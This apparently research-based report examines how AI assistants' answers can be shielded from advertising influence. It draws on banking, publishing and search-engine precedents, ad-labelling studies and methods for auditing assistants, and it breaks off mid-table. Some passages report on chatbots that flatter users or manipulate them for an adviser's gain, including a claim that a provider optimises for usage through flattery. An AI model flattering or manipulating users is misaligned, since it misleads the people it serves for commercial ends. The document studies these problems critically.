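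In this design, advertisers bid on broad categories such as airlines and don't receive the user's question. This separation protects privacy but makes targeting less precise. A low-cost airline would bid the same amount for a family on a budget as for an executive who wants business class. Narrower categories would make targeting more precise.

The inserted ads still interrupt the answer, and users may not welcome them even when they are labeled. In a survey of 48 people that Xu and colleagues ran in April 2025, 31 considered ads in model responses unacceptable and two considered them acceptable. But the separation takes little computing. In a simulation with 100,000 advertisers and 100 possible positions in an answer, the auction took about 1.25 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

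## Keeping sales staff and revenue targets away from answers

Even with separate software, an executive can ask the people who build an assistant to help raise revenue in a weak quarter. A provider also has to decide who reports to whom, what earns a bonus, and who can block a change that would make money at users' expense. For each main choice, the table gives an example of a strict rule and a way someone could get around it.

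| Choice | A strict rule | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting lines | The answer and ad teams share no boss below the chief executive | The chief executive gives both teams the same target |
| Pay | Bonuses for answer staff don't depend on ad revenue or on how much people use the assistant | Staff own shares, and the share price depends on ad revenue |
| Access to ad revenue | People who compare new models can't look up what each one earns | A manager mentions the figure in a meeting |
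| Veto over launches | A named person outside the sales side can stop any change to answers | The company replaces that person |
| Protection for staff who report breaches | Staff can go to someone outside the company without risking their jobs | Few employees have access to the evidence |
| Trustees | An outside body must approve changes to the commerce policy | The company tells the body afterwards |

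### Stock analysts and the banks that employ them

Investment banks earn fees from companies that sell shares or merge, and also employ analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. A bank whose analyst criticises a company may lose that company as a client. In 2003 and 2004, twelve banks settled charges over biased research they had published to please such clients during the dot-com boom. The ten that settled first paid about $1.4 billion.

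Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) lists the settlement's main terms. Under court supervision, the banks had to put up hard barriers between analysts and bankers, pay for independent research and publish standard disclosures. Analysts and bankers often needed a chaperone from the legal or compliance department to talk to each other.

At about the same time, the industry's own regulatory bodies tightened the rules on research for every bank. Shane Corwin, Stephannie Larocque and Michael Stegemoller could therefore compare the twelve sanctioned banks, which faced both the settlement and the new rules, with banks that faced only the rules. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) summarises the results for 1998 to 2009. The researchers subtracted the median recommendation for each share from each analyst's recommendation,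 then tested whether analysts rated companies more favourably if those companies had hired the analyst's bank to sell shares or bonds or to advise on a merger.

Before the settlement, analysts at both groups of banks favoured clients. Afterwards the bias fell by as much as 81% at the sanctioned banks but stayed strong at the others. The remaining bias at the sanctioned banks came only from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, and it had disappeared by the end of the period. At the other banks, analysts favoured clients whether they had joined before or after the settlement.

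The researchers conclude that the settlement raised the expected cost of biased research, p × L in the inequality G < p × L. They can't separate the effect of the punishment from that of the barriers, because the same twelve banks received both. But the industry-wide rules had little effect at unpunished large banks.

The settlement may also have moved some of the bias elsewhere. Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who forecast banks' earnings. These analysts gave more optimistic forecasts at the start of the year for banks that might one day employ them, and more pessimistic ones at the end, which the banks could then beat. The pattern became stronger after the settlement. An AI provider could have a similar problem if the people who tune its answers hope to work next in its ad business or at a large advertiser.

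The settlement's restrictions are no longer in force. The US Securities and Exchange Commission consented to ending them on 5 December 2025, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), and a federal court has since approved the change. The banks had complained that the rules blocked harmless contact. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) gives the example of a banker listening silently to an analyst's call with a company's managers.

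Rule 2241, which dates from 2015, remains in force and also covers more than 250 other firms. It bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and it bars analysts from soliciting banking business. Robert Cook, who heads FINRA, the industry body that wrote the rule, defends the change in *Time to Move On*. He points out that the settlement didn't prevent misconduct either. FINRA fined ten banks, several of them bound by the settlement, after their analysts helped pitch for a planned share sale by the retailer Toys "R" Us.

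Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the SEC, fears that corrupt research will return without the chaperones. Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller's data can't show whether he is right, because they end six years before Rule 2241 began. The weak results of the earlier industry-wide rules give Levitt's concern some support, though.

### Publications that depend on their advertisers

Newspapers and magazines have a strong professional norm against letting advertisers influence what they print, but few have faced a court order or large fine for breaking it. In 1996, editors at several American personal finance magazines said in print that advertisers had no influence on their articles. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2005) tested that claim using mutual fund recommendations from 1997 to 2002 in three of these magazines and two national newspapers.

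For each fund and month, they estimated the chance of a mention from how much the fund's company had spent on advertising in that publication over the previous year. They controlled for the fund's returns, costs, size and independent ratings, and for the company's advertising elsewhere.

| Publication | Share of ad revenue from mutual funds | Effect of $1 million in ads on a fund's chance of a favourable mention |
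|---|---|---|
| Kiplinger's Personal Finance | 28% | Up 0.1 points, from a typical 0.08% |
| SmartMoney | 16% | Up 0.2 points, from a typical 0.2% |
| Money | 15% | Up 0.2 points, from a typical 0.5% |
| Wall Street Journal | 3.8% | No significant effect |
| New York Times | 1.1% | No significant effect |

On Money's annual list of 100 recommended funds, advertisers' funds took eight or nine places that would otherwise have gone to other funds. Companies did not choose their advertising at random, so the study can't completely rule out another cause. But advertising didn't bring more negative mentions, which it should have done if the magazines were simply covering funds their readers had heard of. The comparison with the newspapers is weaker, because the Wall Street Journal column mostly reported news and rarely made recommendations.

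A fund that received a favourable mention in one of the magazines typically grew by 7% to 8% over the next year from new investment. Readers lost little, because the funds that advertising had pushed off the lists would have earned similar returns. This kind of bias is hard to stop because the advertiser gains while readers have no bad result to complain about. A publication without advertisers didn't necessarily give better advice. Consumer Reports accepts no advertising, yet the American share funds it recommended did slightly worse than similar funds before adjusting for risk.

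Reuter had earlier compared wine ratings in Wine Spectator, which accepts advertising and says its critics taste blind, with those in Wine Advocate, which takes no ads. After adjusting for Wine Advocate's ratings, Reuter found that advertisers' wines scored just under one point higher in Wine Spectator than other wines. Advertisers were no more likely to win Wine Spectator's awards than other producers with the same ratings. Blind tasting seems to have worked fairly well, though Reuter found weak evidence that the magazine selectively retasted advertisers' wines. An AI provider could introduce a similar bias if its evaluators didn't know who advertised but a manager who did know chose which tests to repeat.

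Advertisers may care more about what a publication leaves out. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), Beattie, Durante and colleagues compared American newspapers' coverage of car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014 with the advertising they received from each manufacturer. Newspapers covered their own advertisers' recalls less, especially the serious ones. Readers' tastes can't easily explain this, because readers want to know about dangerous cars. Competition from other newspapers for readers reduced the bias, while competition from online platforms for advertising increased it.

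### Google's search and advertising teams in 2019

Google has long kept a firewall between its search and advertising teams. In February 2019, it declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, because it worried about missing that quarter's search revenue target. For seven weeks, search and Chrome browser engineers had to work out why searches had slowed, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Revenue Emergency Blurred Line Between Search, Ads*.

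The US government's antitrust case against Google made some executives' emails public in 2023. In one thread, *Re: Getting ridiculous*, Ben Gomes, then the head of search, and other executives discuss a request from finance staff to raise the target for daily users by a few million. Shashi Thakur, who led much of the engineering for search, refused, writing, "There was a good reason our founders separated search from ads."

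Google also had a company-wide goal of 2% more commercial searches that year. Thakur pointed out that Google might miss it with a better search engine, because people who find a product quickly search less. Nick Fox, the head of product for search, compared Google to a factory in which the ads team was responsible for the price of each widget and the search team for the quantity. If Google planned to increase revenue by 10% and the ads team earned 6% more per search, the number of searches would have to rise by about 3.8%, which only the people behind the firewall could achieve.

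Gomes replied that search was "getting too close to the money". He would let his team investigate a loss of searches, but not help with a loss of revenue.

The code yellow ended in March, when the ads team reached its targets by earning more per search. Prabhakar Raghavan, who led advertising, warned Gomes that the team would still fall badly short for the year without "drastic steps on the query side". Gomes drafted an angry reply, which appears in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). He wrote that Google could easily increase searches in ways that were bad for users. He thought that judging launches by the number of searches would have a "subtly bad effect" even if Google decided against those methods. A team that tests many harmless-looking changes and keeps the ones that increase searches will tend to keep some that make people search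 twice for the same thing.

At the trial, Gomes said he had written the email in a moment of annoyance, did not believe he had sent it, and would never have done the things it described, such as turning off spelling correction. He also said the ads team wanted to keep users for the long run as much as he did.

The two sides eventually agreed on a different measure, "semantic user needs", which groups similar searches together. Someone who searches for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" adds two searches but only one need. This removed the reward for making people search repeatedly for the same thing, although the measure still rose as people used Google for more things.

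In May, Jerry Dischler of the ads team asked for help with another quarter, warning in the email *Re: Important SQV Update* that sales staff would otherwise miss their quota for the second quarter in a row and that the share price would suffer. One option was to undo a change to Chrome. Anil Sabharwal, the head of Chrome, wrote that everyone agreed this would be worse for users. Sabharwal resisted, partly because it would demoralise the team, and offered other ways to get more searches. Dischler also asked about "ranking tweaks", which in context seem to mean changes to the order of suggestions in Chrome's address bar, not of search results.

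The emails don't show that any advertiser bought a better place in the organic results. A Google spokesman, quoted in The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023), said that neither Google's ads systems nor the ads shown for a search affected those results. Even if that is true, revenue targets could still influence which changes the company makes to search for everyone.

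Raghavan, an executive from the advertising side, replaced Gomes as head of search in 2020, though the emails give no reason to think that the dispute caused this. The public learned of the dispute only because of a lawsuit, more than four years after it happened.

### Trustees with a vote

Some news companies have given outsiders formal power to protect their independence. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it created a Founders Share, which trustees hold to protect principles dating from 1941, including that Reuters must never pass into the hands of a single interest, group or faction. The trustees can outvote all other shareholders if someone acquires enough ordinary shares to threaten those principles.

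In 2008 the trustees nevertheless allowed the Canadian company Thomson to take over Reuters, which gave the Thomson family's holding company a majority of the shares. The family promised to uphold the principles, and the trustees kept their special share in the combined company, Thomson Reuters. The trustees may well have been right that Reuters was safer with a strong owner. But the case shows that trustees can waive a rule when the company's future seems to depend on it.

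The Dow Jones special committee had less power. In 2007 the Bancroft family agreed to sell Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation for about $5 billion. To protect the newspaper's independence, the two companies set up a five-member committee whose approval was needed to hire or fire the paper's top editors. A few months after the sale, the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned under pressure from the new owners. The committee objected that it had heard about the resignation too late, but Brauchli had already agreed to go. The committee later approved the owners' choice of successor.

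These two cases suggest that a veto over dismissals is weak if a company can persuade someone to resign, and that trustees need to hear about a decision before the company makes it. But neither body was responsible for policing advertising, and two cases without a comparison group can't show how well trustees work in general.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has disclosed much less about separating its staff than about separating its software. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, lists OpenAI's five advertising principles as mission alignment, answer independence, conversation privacy, choice and control, and long-term value. None of these determines who may see ad revenue figures, what earns a bonus or who can stop a launch.

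Some executives are responsible for both advertising and the assistant itself. In February 2026 OpenAI's head of applications was Fidji Simo, who had earlier helped build Facebook's advertising business. In an interview described in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT* (Heath, 2026), she discussed both the ads and the company's plans for new models, and said that ads would "probably forever" bring in a minority of OpenAI's revenue.

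A low share of revenue would help, but the magazines' records suggest that even a minority share can be too much. Mutual funds supplied only 15% of Money magazine's advertising revenue. So it also matters how much of ChatGPT's income comes from any single industry whose products it recommends, such as travel or electronics.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a launch. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 Update* (2026) welcomes this but notes that the public doesn't know when or why it happened, and questions how independently OpenAI's nonprofit oversees the business. The committee's job is safety, so a model that slightly favoured advertisers might not concern it. But the testimony suggests that a veto is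 workable even at a company that releases models quickly.

### Which rules to adopt first

The example policy bans choosing which version to release by its ad results. The simplest rule to adopt is that ban, extended to cover the number of conversations. At Google, the search team worried more about such targets than about requests from any advertiser. OpenAI would still need a way to measure whether people find ChatGPT useful. It could follow Google's compromise and count the different needs that ChatGPT meets, but it should also check whether users got what they wanted, because an assistant can raise that count by suggesting new things to buy.

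Like bankers under Rule 2241, ad staff should not supervise the people who work on answers, influence their pay or review their work before release. NYU Stern proposes that regulators require a strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that align models, along with regular independent audits. Auditors can check such rules fairly easily because bonus plans and reporting lines are written down. Share ownership is harder to restrict, because most employees at a technology company own shares and a ban would make hiring difficult.

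The analysts' record also suggests that the rules will do little unless the company faces a penalty for breaking them. A provider could sign a contract that requires it to pay one if an auditor finds that it based a launch decision on revenue. Staff would need a way to report such a breach directly to the auditor, since outsiders would otherwise need another lawsuit to see the emails.

### Zoë Hitzig's proposals

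Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on how OpenAI builds and prices its models, resigned in February 2026, the week the company began testing ads. She explained her reasons in a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. Hitzig doesn't consider advertising immoral and expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles. But she feared that later versions would not, because the ad business would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules.

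Hitzig also cited reports that OpenAI already optimises for daily active users, probably by making the model more flattering. Thakur refused to accept this kind of target at Google. OpenAI says that advertising supports its mission by making AI "more accessible" and that the ads do not affect answers. Hitzig agrees that ads can help pay for wide access, but argues that OpenAI has other ways to provide it.

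Her first proposal is a cross-subsidy. Businesses that use AI for work that employees once did, such as writing property listings, would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. American telephone companies already pay into a similar fund for rural and low-income customers. A 10% surcharge would need $25 billion of business sales to replace the $2.5 billion that OpenAI aimed to earn from ads in 2026, and $1 trillion to replace its goal of $100 billion for 2030. OpenAI could therefore have used a surcharge to avoid starting ads more easily than it could use one to replace them after they had grown. One company would also find it hard to introduce a surcharge alone, because business customers could move to a cheaper rival.

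Hitzig's second proposal is to allow advertising under the oversight of a board with binding powers. Independent experts and user representatives on the board would decide which conversation data OpenAI could use to target ads, which policy changes counted as material and what the company had to tell users. Her precedents are German law, which gives workers up to half the seats on large companies' supervisory boards, and Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on content Meta must follow.

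Such a board could stop OpenAI from quietly weakening its commerce policy. But as Hitzig describes it, the board would have no say over how the company trains its models, sets targets or chooses which version to release. OpenAI could comply with every ruling on data and still judge ChatGPT by how often people came back. The board would also need advance notice of decisions and its own access to internal records, or it could end up in the same position as the Dow Jones committee.

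Under the third proposal, users' data would belong to a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests. Hitzig's example is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members store their health records on an encrypted platform and decide case by case whether researchers may use them. The members also elect an ethics board to review the requests. A trust or cooperative for assistant users would limit what advertisers could learn from conversations and give someone other than OpenAI the power to refuse requests for the data. The arrangement is harder to apply to an assistant, which has to read a conversation to answer it, so the trust could control only what happens to the data afterwards.

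## Labelling what is paid for

A firewall and strict rules for staff protect the organic answer, but users also need to know which parts of a response an advertiser has bought. Providers usually label these parts with a word such as "Ad" or "Sponsored". Search engines have used similar labels for more than twenty years. Anyone could see the labels change, so p, the chance of detection in the inequality G < p × L, was close to 100%. Search engines still made the labels fainter because they lost very little by doing so.

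### The FTC's letters of 2002 and 2013

In July 2001 Commercial Alert, a consumer group associated with Ralph Nader, filed a complaint with the FTC alleging that seven companies, including Microsoft and AOL Time Warner, were putting advertisements into search results without telling users clearly. In InternetNews' *Nader Group Criticizes Pay-for-Placement Search Engines*, the group's director, Gary Ruskin, argued that such companies should "be required to say that the ads are ads".

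FTC staff (2002) replied the following June. They considered labels such as "Resources" and "Spotlight" too vague and urged search engines to mark paid rankings clearly, but recommended no formal action. Of the companies' 12 search sites, 11 already kept paid rankings apart from other results. Some companies also sold paid inclusion, in which a website pays to enter the pool of pages that a search engine can show. The staff thought none of them disclosed this adequately. Even then, companies were more open about payments that produced a separate list than about payments that affected which pages could appear.

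Search engine users were unlikely to punish poor disclosure of paid listings. In a survey that the FTC cited, 60% of American internet users had never heard that some search engines took fees for prominent listings. After learning this, 80% called disclosure important, but only 30% said a clear notice would make them less likely to use a search engine.

In June 2013 the FTC wrote to seven general search engines and 17 specialised ones, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The shading behind ads had become so pale that some users might not see it. The FTC recommended stronger shading, a clear border or both, together with a text label, and it wanted an audible disclosure when a device read results aloud. In its cover letter to the specialised engines, it also asked them to make clear if payment had even partly determined their results. But the FTC accepted any method that users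 would notice and understand, so the search engines kept a lot of freedom.

### How Google's labels changed

The table shows how Google has marked the ads above its search results. Most of the dates up to 2020 come from Search Engine Land's *A visual history of Google ad labeling in search results*.

| Date | Design |
|---|---|
| Until 2013 | A shaded box, first blue, then yellow from 2007, violet from 2010 and yellow again from 2011 |
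| 2014 | No shading; a small yellow "Ad" label beside each ad |
| 2016 | A green label, the same colour as the web address |
| 2017 | Green letters with a thin green outline |
| 2019 on phones, January 2020 on computers | Black letters with no outline |
| 2022 | "Sponsored" in bold black on its own line |
| October 2025 | One "Sponsored results" heading above a group of up to four ads |

Google tested these designs before adopting them, and mentioned "months of testing" when it switched from blue to yellow (Google, 2007). In *Google's Advertisement Labeling in 2014*, Edelman (2014) measured the shading on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The shading lightened from 0.935 in 2007 to 0.960 in 2013, then disappeared. The yellow label shrank from 40 pixels wide in early tests to 22. Edelman, who also consulted for some of Google's competitors, argued that the FTC had asked for both visual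 cues and a text label. Google read the FTC's 2013 letter as allowing it to use either one.

About two years after that letter, Search Engine Land's *After FTC Guidelines, Ad Demarcations In Search Engine Results Have Become More Muted* reported that Google, Bing and Yahoo had dropped nearly all their ad shading. It found no sign that the FTC had responded.

Public complaints got a faster response. In January 2020 Google brought its black "Ad" label to search results on computers and put small site icons in the same position beside unpaid results. A Google spokesman said the design followed the FTC's guidelines, but a news report quoted on DSHR's Blog (2020) noted that it ignored the advice on shading and borders. After a backlash, Google began trying other designs almost immediately.

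The later labels are larger. In *Helping you easily identify information sources in Search*, Google said it wanted the 2022 label to be prominent and clear. Google says the 2025 heading stays on screen as users scroll, and that a button lets them hide the ads. PPC Land dates the heading's worldwide release to 13 October. Google says people in its tests found the top of the page easier to navigate. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Officially Launches Grouped Ad Label For Search Ads* (2025) says one heading for several ads will probably produce more accidental clicks. Google's finding doesn't settle this, because users can find a page easy to navigate without recognising the ads.

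Labels also depend on what a company counts as paid. In July 2025 Google removed the "Sponsored" label from the top of a block of suggested searches for related products. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Drops Sponsored Label For Find Related Products & Services Ads* quotes Google's explanation that advertisers do not pay for clicks on these suggestions. But clicking one opens another page where Google can sell ads. An assistant that suggests a follow-up question about products raises the same issue.

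### What a clear label costs

Clear labels reduce advertising income. Edelman and Gilchrist (2012), in *Advertising Disclosures*, asked people to research mattresses and cancer treatments through a browser window that secretly changed the labels on real search pages. People who saw "Paid Advertisement" clicked 25% fewer ads than those who saw "Sponsored links" and 27% fewer than those who saw "Ads". They also reported more accurately how many ads they had clicked. The effect was strongest among people with little education or online experience.

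If a search engine earned $1 billion a year from clicks, a 25% drop in clicks would cost it $250 million at unchanged prices. Advertisers might pay more for the remaining clicks, since those would be more likely to be intentional. But a company that cared only about income would still keep the vaguer label unless it expected the label to cost it a similar sum, and the FTC had sent only letters.

Labels can fade without anyone intending to mislead users. A company that tests two designs and keeps the one with more ad clicks will tend to keep the fainter label. Edelman cites figures from Groupon, a discount site that appeared in Google's results both as an ad and as an organic link. Before Google removed the shading, Groupon's organic links received about 15% more clicks than its ads. Afterwards, its ads at one point received 75% more clicks than its organic links. Most users had returned to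 their old habits within three months, so the gain from one redesign may not last, but a company can keep changing the design.

### How many users recognise search ads

Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Investigation On Search Engine Ad Disclosure*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 German internet users in December 2013. They showed them screenshots of Google results and asked them to mark the ads on some and the organic results on others. Only 1.3% marked every area correctly, although 90.8% had rated their search skills as good or very good. Another 9.6% made no wrong marks but missed some areas. Because one mistake on any screenshot counted as a failure, the 1.3% figure doesn't mean that nearly everyone mistakes a typical ad for an organic result.

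Lewandowski, Sünkler and Kerkmann found in *Are Ads on Google Search Engine Results Pages Labeled Clearly Enough?* that people who couldn't mark ads correctly chose ads significantly more often than people who could.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found similar confusion among children in a 2015 survey of about 1,400 families. Among children who used search engines, 31% of those aged 12 to 15 and 16% of those aged 8 to 11 recognised the ads at the top of a Google page, although Google marked each one with the word "Ad".

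A user who mistakes an ad for an organic result isn't always worse off. Lewandowski and colleagues cite research in which people found ads and organic results about equally relevant for shopping searches. Edelman, however, found that ads were nearly twice as likely as organic results to lead to sites that failed safety checks, for example by spreading unwanted software.

### The European rule on paid ranking

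The European Union has a stricter rule. Since May 2022 its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned companies from showing search results without clearly disclosing paid ads and any payment made specifically to rank a product higher. The directive lists this practice as unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the missing disclosure affected anyone's decision.

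The rule covers indirect payment too. If a seller agrees to a 12% commission instead of 2% and its coffee grinder moves up the list as a result, the company running the list has to disclose this. An ordinary listing fee doesn't count unless its purpose is a better rank. Marketplaces and comparison sites must also explain the main factors behind their rankings.

The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence a company gives to products, whatever technology it uses, so the rule probably covers an assistant's list of recommended espresso machines. It is less clear whether the rule covers describing one machine more warmly or leaving a rival off the list.

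### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change how advisers behave. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which students guessed the value of coins in jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance and got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses, but some advisers earned more when the guess was high.

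The advisers suggested about $20 on average when the guessers didn't know about this conflict, and about $24 when the experimenters disclosed it. Guessers discounted the advice more heavily after disclosure, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, and disclosure left the advisers with more money and the guessers with less.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offered two explanations. One is that advisers may exaggerate because they expect others to discount their advice. This could apply to any company that measures sales, because if a label reduces sales, the company can respond with a stronger sales pitch. The other is that advisers may feel a warning has made exaggeration fair. This applies more clearly to the managers who decide how hard a language model should promote a product than to the model itself.

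Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure helps. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that it reduced bias when investors could pay to punish an adviser. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers were more likely to refuse the conflict if they had to disclose it, and they then gave better advice. A provider that had to publish each seller's commission might likewise prefer to charge every seller the same fee.

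In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would suggest that they distrusted the adviser. The pressure was weaker when they could decide in private. Most people use an assistant alone, so the problem is probably smaller with assistants.

### Labels in AI assistants

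ChatGPT's first ads were labelled "Sponsored" at the top left of the box below the answer. By late June 2026 OpenAI had changed the label to "Ad" and moved it to the right side of each ad, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026). Edelman and Gilchrist found no significant difference between "Ads" and "Sponsored links", so the new position may matter more than the new word. Google moved its label to the top left in 2022.

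Copilot's ads also appear below the answer. Google's "Sponsored results" heading can appear above or below an AI Overview. When Google places ads inside the overview, users have to notice where the unpaid text stops and resumes.

People seem to prefer a labelled ad outside the answer. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, took 258 conversations and placed the same ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Readers compared these versions in pairs, with and without a "Sponsored" label, and made 18,576 judgments in all. For each position, the researchers estimated a strength v from the readers' choices. If ties and the order of presentation are left aside, the chance that readers prefer position A to position B is

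P(A preferred to B) = v_A / (v_A + v_B)

Labelled ads had a preference strength of 0.364 when placed after the answer and 0.252 when placed late in it, so readers with a preference would choose the ad after the answer about 59% of the time. Without a label, they would choose the ad inside the text about 56% of the time. Readers also said they would be most likely to click a labelled ad if it came after the answer, so a provider may not lose clicks by putting it there. But they were judging text on a page and could click differently in practice.

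A label can lower trust in the assistant as well as in the ad. Ji and colleagues describe an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which the AI seemed less neutral to users when a product they had asked for carried an ad disclosure. This gives a provider another reason to keep ads out of the answer.

Lower trust does not necessarily protect users. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above conversations with a chatbot that flattered users and agreed with them. A banner disclosing only that the chatbot was an AI had no significant effect on how people rated it. Banners that warned of the flattery lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reduce the chatbot's influence. Labels also had little effect in the e-book experiment.

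More specific warnings can change opinions more. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed an AI adviser's manipulative tactics. Users who saw it rated their trust in the adviser's good intentions at an average of 3.51, compared with 5.02 for those who didn't. They still rated its advice lower than the other group did after both groups learned its real incentive. Both groups also came to trust AI in general less, so one manipulative assistant could damage trust in honest ones.

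### Slanted wording and missing products

A label works best on a separate box because users can ignore the box and still have the whole answer. Suppose an assistant recommends three espresso machines and says the sponsor's makes "rich, café-quality coffee" but calls another "adequate". Users who saw a notice that payment had affected the wording still wouldn't know how a neutral description would read, so they couldn't judge how far to discount the praise. If the provider put the notice on every answer to be safe, users would also have reason to doubt descriptions that no one had paid for.

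If an assistant leaves a machine out of its answer, there is nothing to label. FTC staff wrote in 2002 that if every site in a search engine had paid to be included, the company should disclose this about the whole service. An assistant could partly solve the problem in the same way, by stating that it had compared 12 of the 40 machines on sale, all from sellers that pay the provider. Users would then know to look elsewhere, but not which machine they had missed. Labelling also requires the provider to know about the payment, and labels on ads from outside tools can be lost before the answer reaches the user.

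Software can find some unlabelled ads. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on answers into which language models had inserted ads, then changed the style of the ads, for example from open promotion to a passing mention among several options. Detectors that located the advertised item in the text still worked well, but simpler ones that could run on a user's own device became unreliable. Such detectors can't find an omitted product or tell a paid recommendation from an unpaid one with the same wording.

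### Testing a label with users

A designer can test each part of a label separately, with versions assigned to users at random.

| Choice | Evidence so far | Test with users |
|---|---|---|
| The word | "Paid Advertisement" reduced ad clicks by about a quarter | Ask how many ads they clicked and compare with the record |
| The ad's position | Readers prefer labelled ads after the answer | Ask them to mark where the answer ends |
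| Shading or a border | Groupon's ad clicks jumped when the shading went | Ask them to mark everything paid for, on cheap phones as well as good screens |
| One heading or a label on each ad | Critics expect one heading to cause confusion | Scroll to the last ad and ask whether it is paid for |
| Spoken answers | The FTC wanted an audible disclosure | Play the answer and ask which product was advertised |
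| Affiliate commission | Disclosure on a requested product can lower trust | Ask whether the provider earns anything if they buy |

The test should also count organic recommendations that users wrongly mark as paid. In an invented example, 85% of users recognise an ad under one design, but 40% also mark an organic recommendation as paid. Under another design, the figures are 80% and 10%. The second design is better because its users can tell ads from organic recommendations more reliably.

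Besides measuring recognition, a tester can repeat the last step of the e-book experiment by revealing who paid and counting how many users change their minds. If many more switch than in a group that saw no ads, the label did not give users the information they needed when they chose.

Language models can't yet replace people in these tests. Ai and colleagues asked eight leading models to make the same comparisons as their human readers. When the researchers swapped the order of the two versions, the models' judgments were inconsistent 31% of the time on average, and about 24% of the time for the most consistent model.

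The provider should set the required recognition rate before the test and keep ad income out of the decision. It would need about 900 users per version to detect a rise in recognition from 80% to 85%, given the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real change. OpenAI has enough users to test every change to its label this way. Outsiders could run a similar test with altered copies of ChatGPT's pages, much as Edelman and Gilchrist did with search results.

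## Testing answers for paid influence

A ranking audit tests whether payment changes which products an assistant recommends, the order it lists them in or the words it uses to describe them. Label tests only show whether users can tell an ad from an answer, not whether the ad changed the answer. To run a ranking audit, the auditor chooses questions, decides what to measure, sets up a comparison, repeats the questions, analyses the answers and publishes the results. The comparison is the hardest part, because it requires answers both with and without payment, and users receive only one of the two.

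### Choosing questions that people really ask

Researchers often write their own test questions, which may not resemble what people type. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) instead uses questions from two public collections of chatbot conversations. A language model flagged 3,432 messages that seemed to ask for buying advice. The researchers kept 2,528 after human checks, then narrowed these to 117 general questions about physical products for their audit. The typical question was eight words long, and they submitted each one with its original spelling. The questions are realistic but not representative of shoppers in general, because people in these collections are more interested in technology than the average shopper.

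The choice of questions also affects how many ads an audit collects. Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising* reports ads in 72% of responses to prompts that asked where to buy something or gave a price limit, but in about 13% of responses to questions about quality, such as which car is most comfortable. An audit should include both kinds, because a provider that tilted its answers might gain more from questions about quality, since the users asking them haven't yet settled on a product.

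### Deciding what to measure

An auditor can measure five things in each answer.

| Outcome | What to record | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Whether the answer names the brand | Software counts "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as two products |
| Position | Whether the brand comes first | Average position gets worse when a brand gains mentions lower down |
| Praise | How warmly the answer describes the product | The brand's name sways the judge |
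| Omitted faults | How many known faults the answer leaves out | The auditor picks the faults after reading the answers |
| Price | The price of the first recommendation, compared with the cheapest suitable product | Shops change their prices during the test |

A brand's average position can worsen even when payment has only helped it. Suppose an espresso brand appears in 20 of 100 answers, always first, and payment gets it into 20 more, always fourth. Its average position worsens from 1 to 2.5. It is safer to count how often the brand comes first and report how often it is mentioned separately.

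Most auditors would use a language model to score praise, and they should hide the brand's name from it. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took real pairs of search queries and ads from advertising logs and changed only the advertiser's name. This changed GPT-4o's ratings of how well the ads matched the queries, and two widely recognised companies generally scored higher than others. The study covered only relevance ratings, but brand names may well affect scores for praise too.

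Identifying whether an answer mentions a product takes less judgment than identifying whether it praises one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared a model's annotations with those of people. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.88 for the list of recommended products and 0.70 for whether the answer called a product the best.

The auditor should choose one main outcome before collecting any answers. An auditor who tests five independent outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm.

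### Switching ads on and off at random

An auditor can create the comparison in three main ways.

| Design | Who can run it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test with ads on or off at random | The provider | Outsiders have to trust the provider |
| Before and after a campaign starts or ends | An advertiser, or an outsider who knows the dates | Other things change at the same time |
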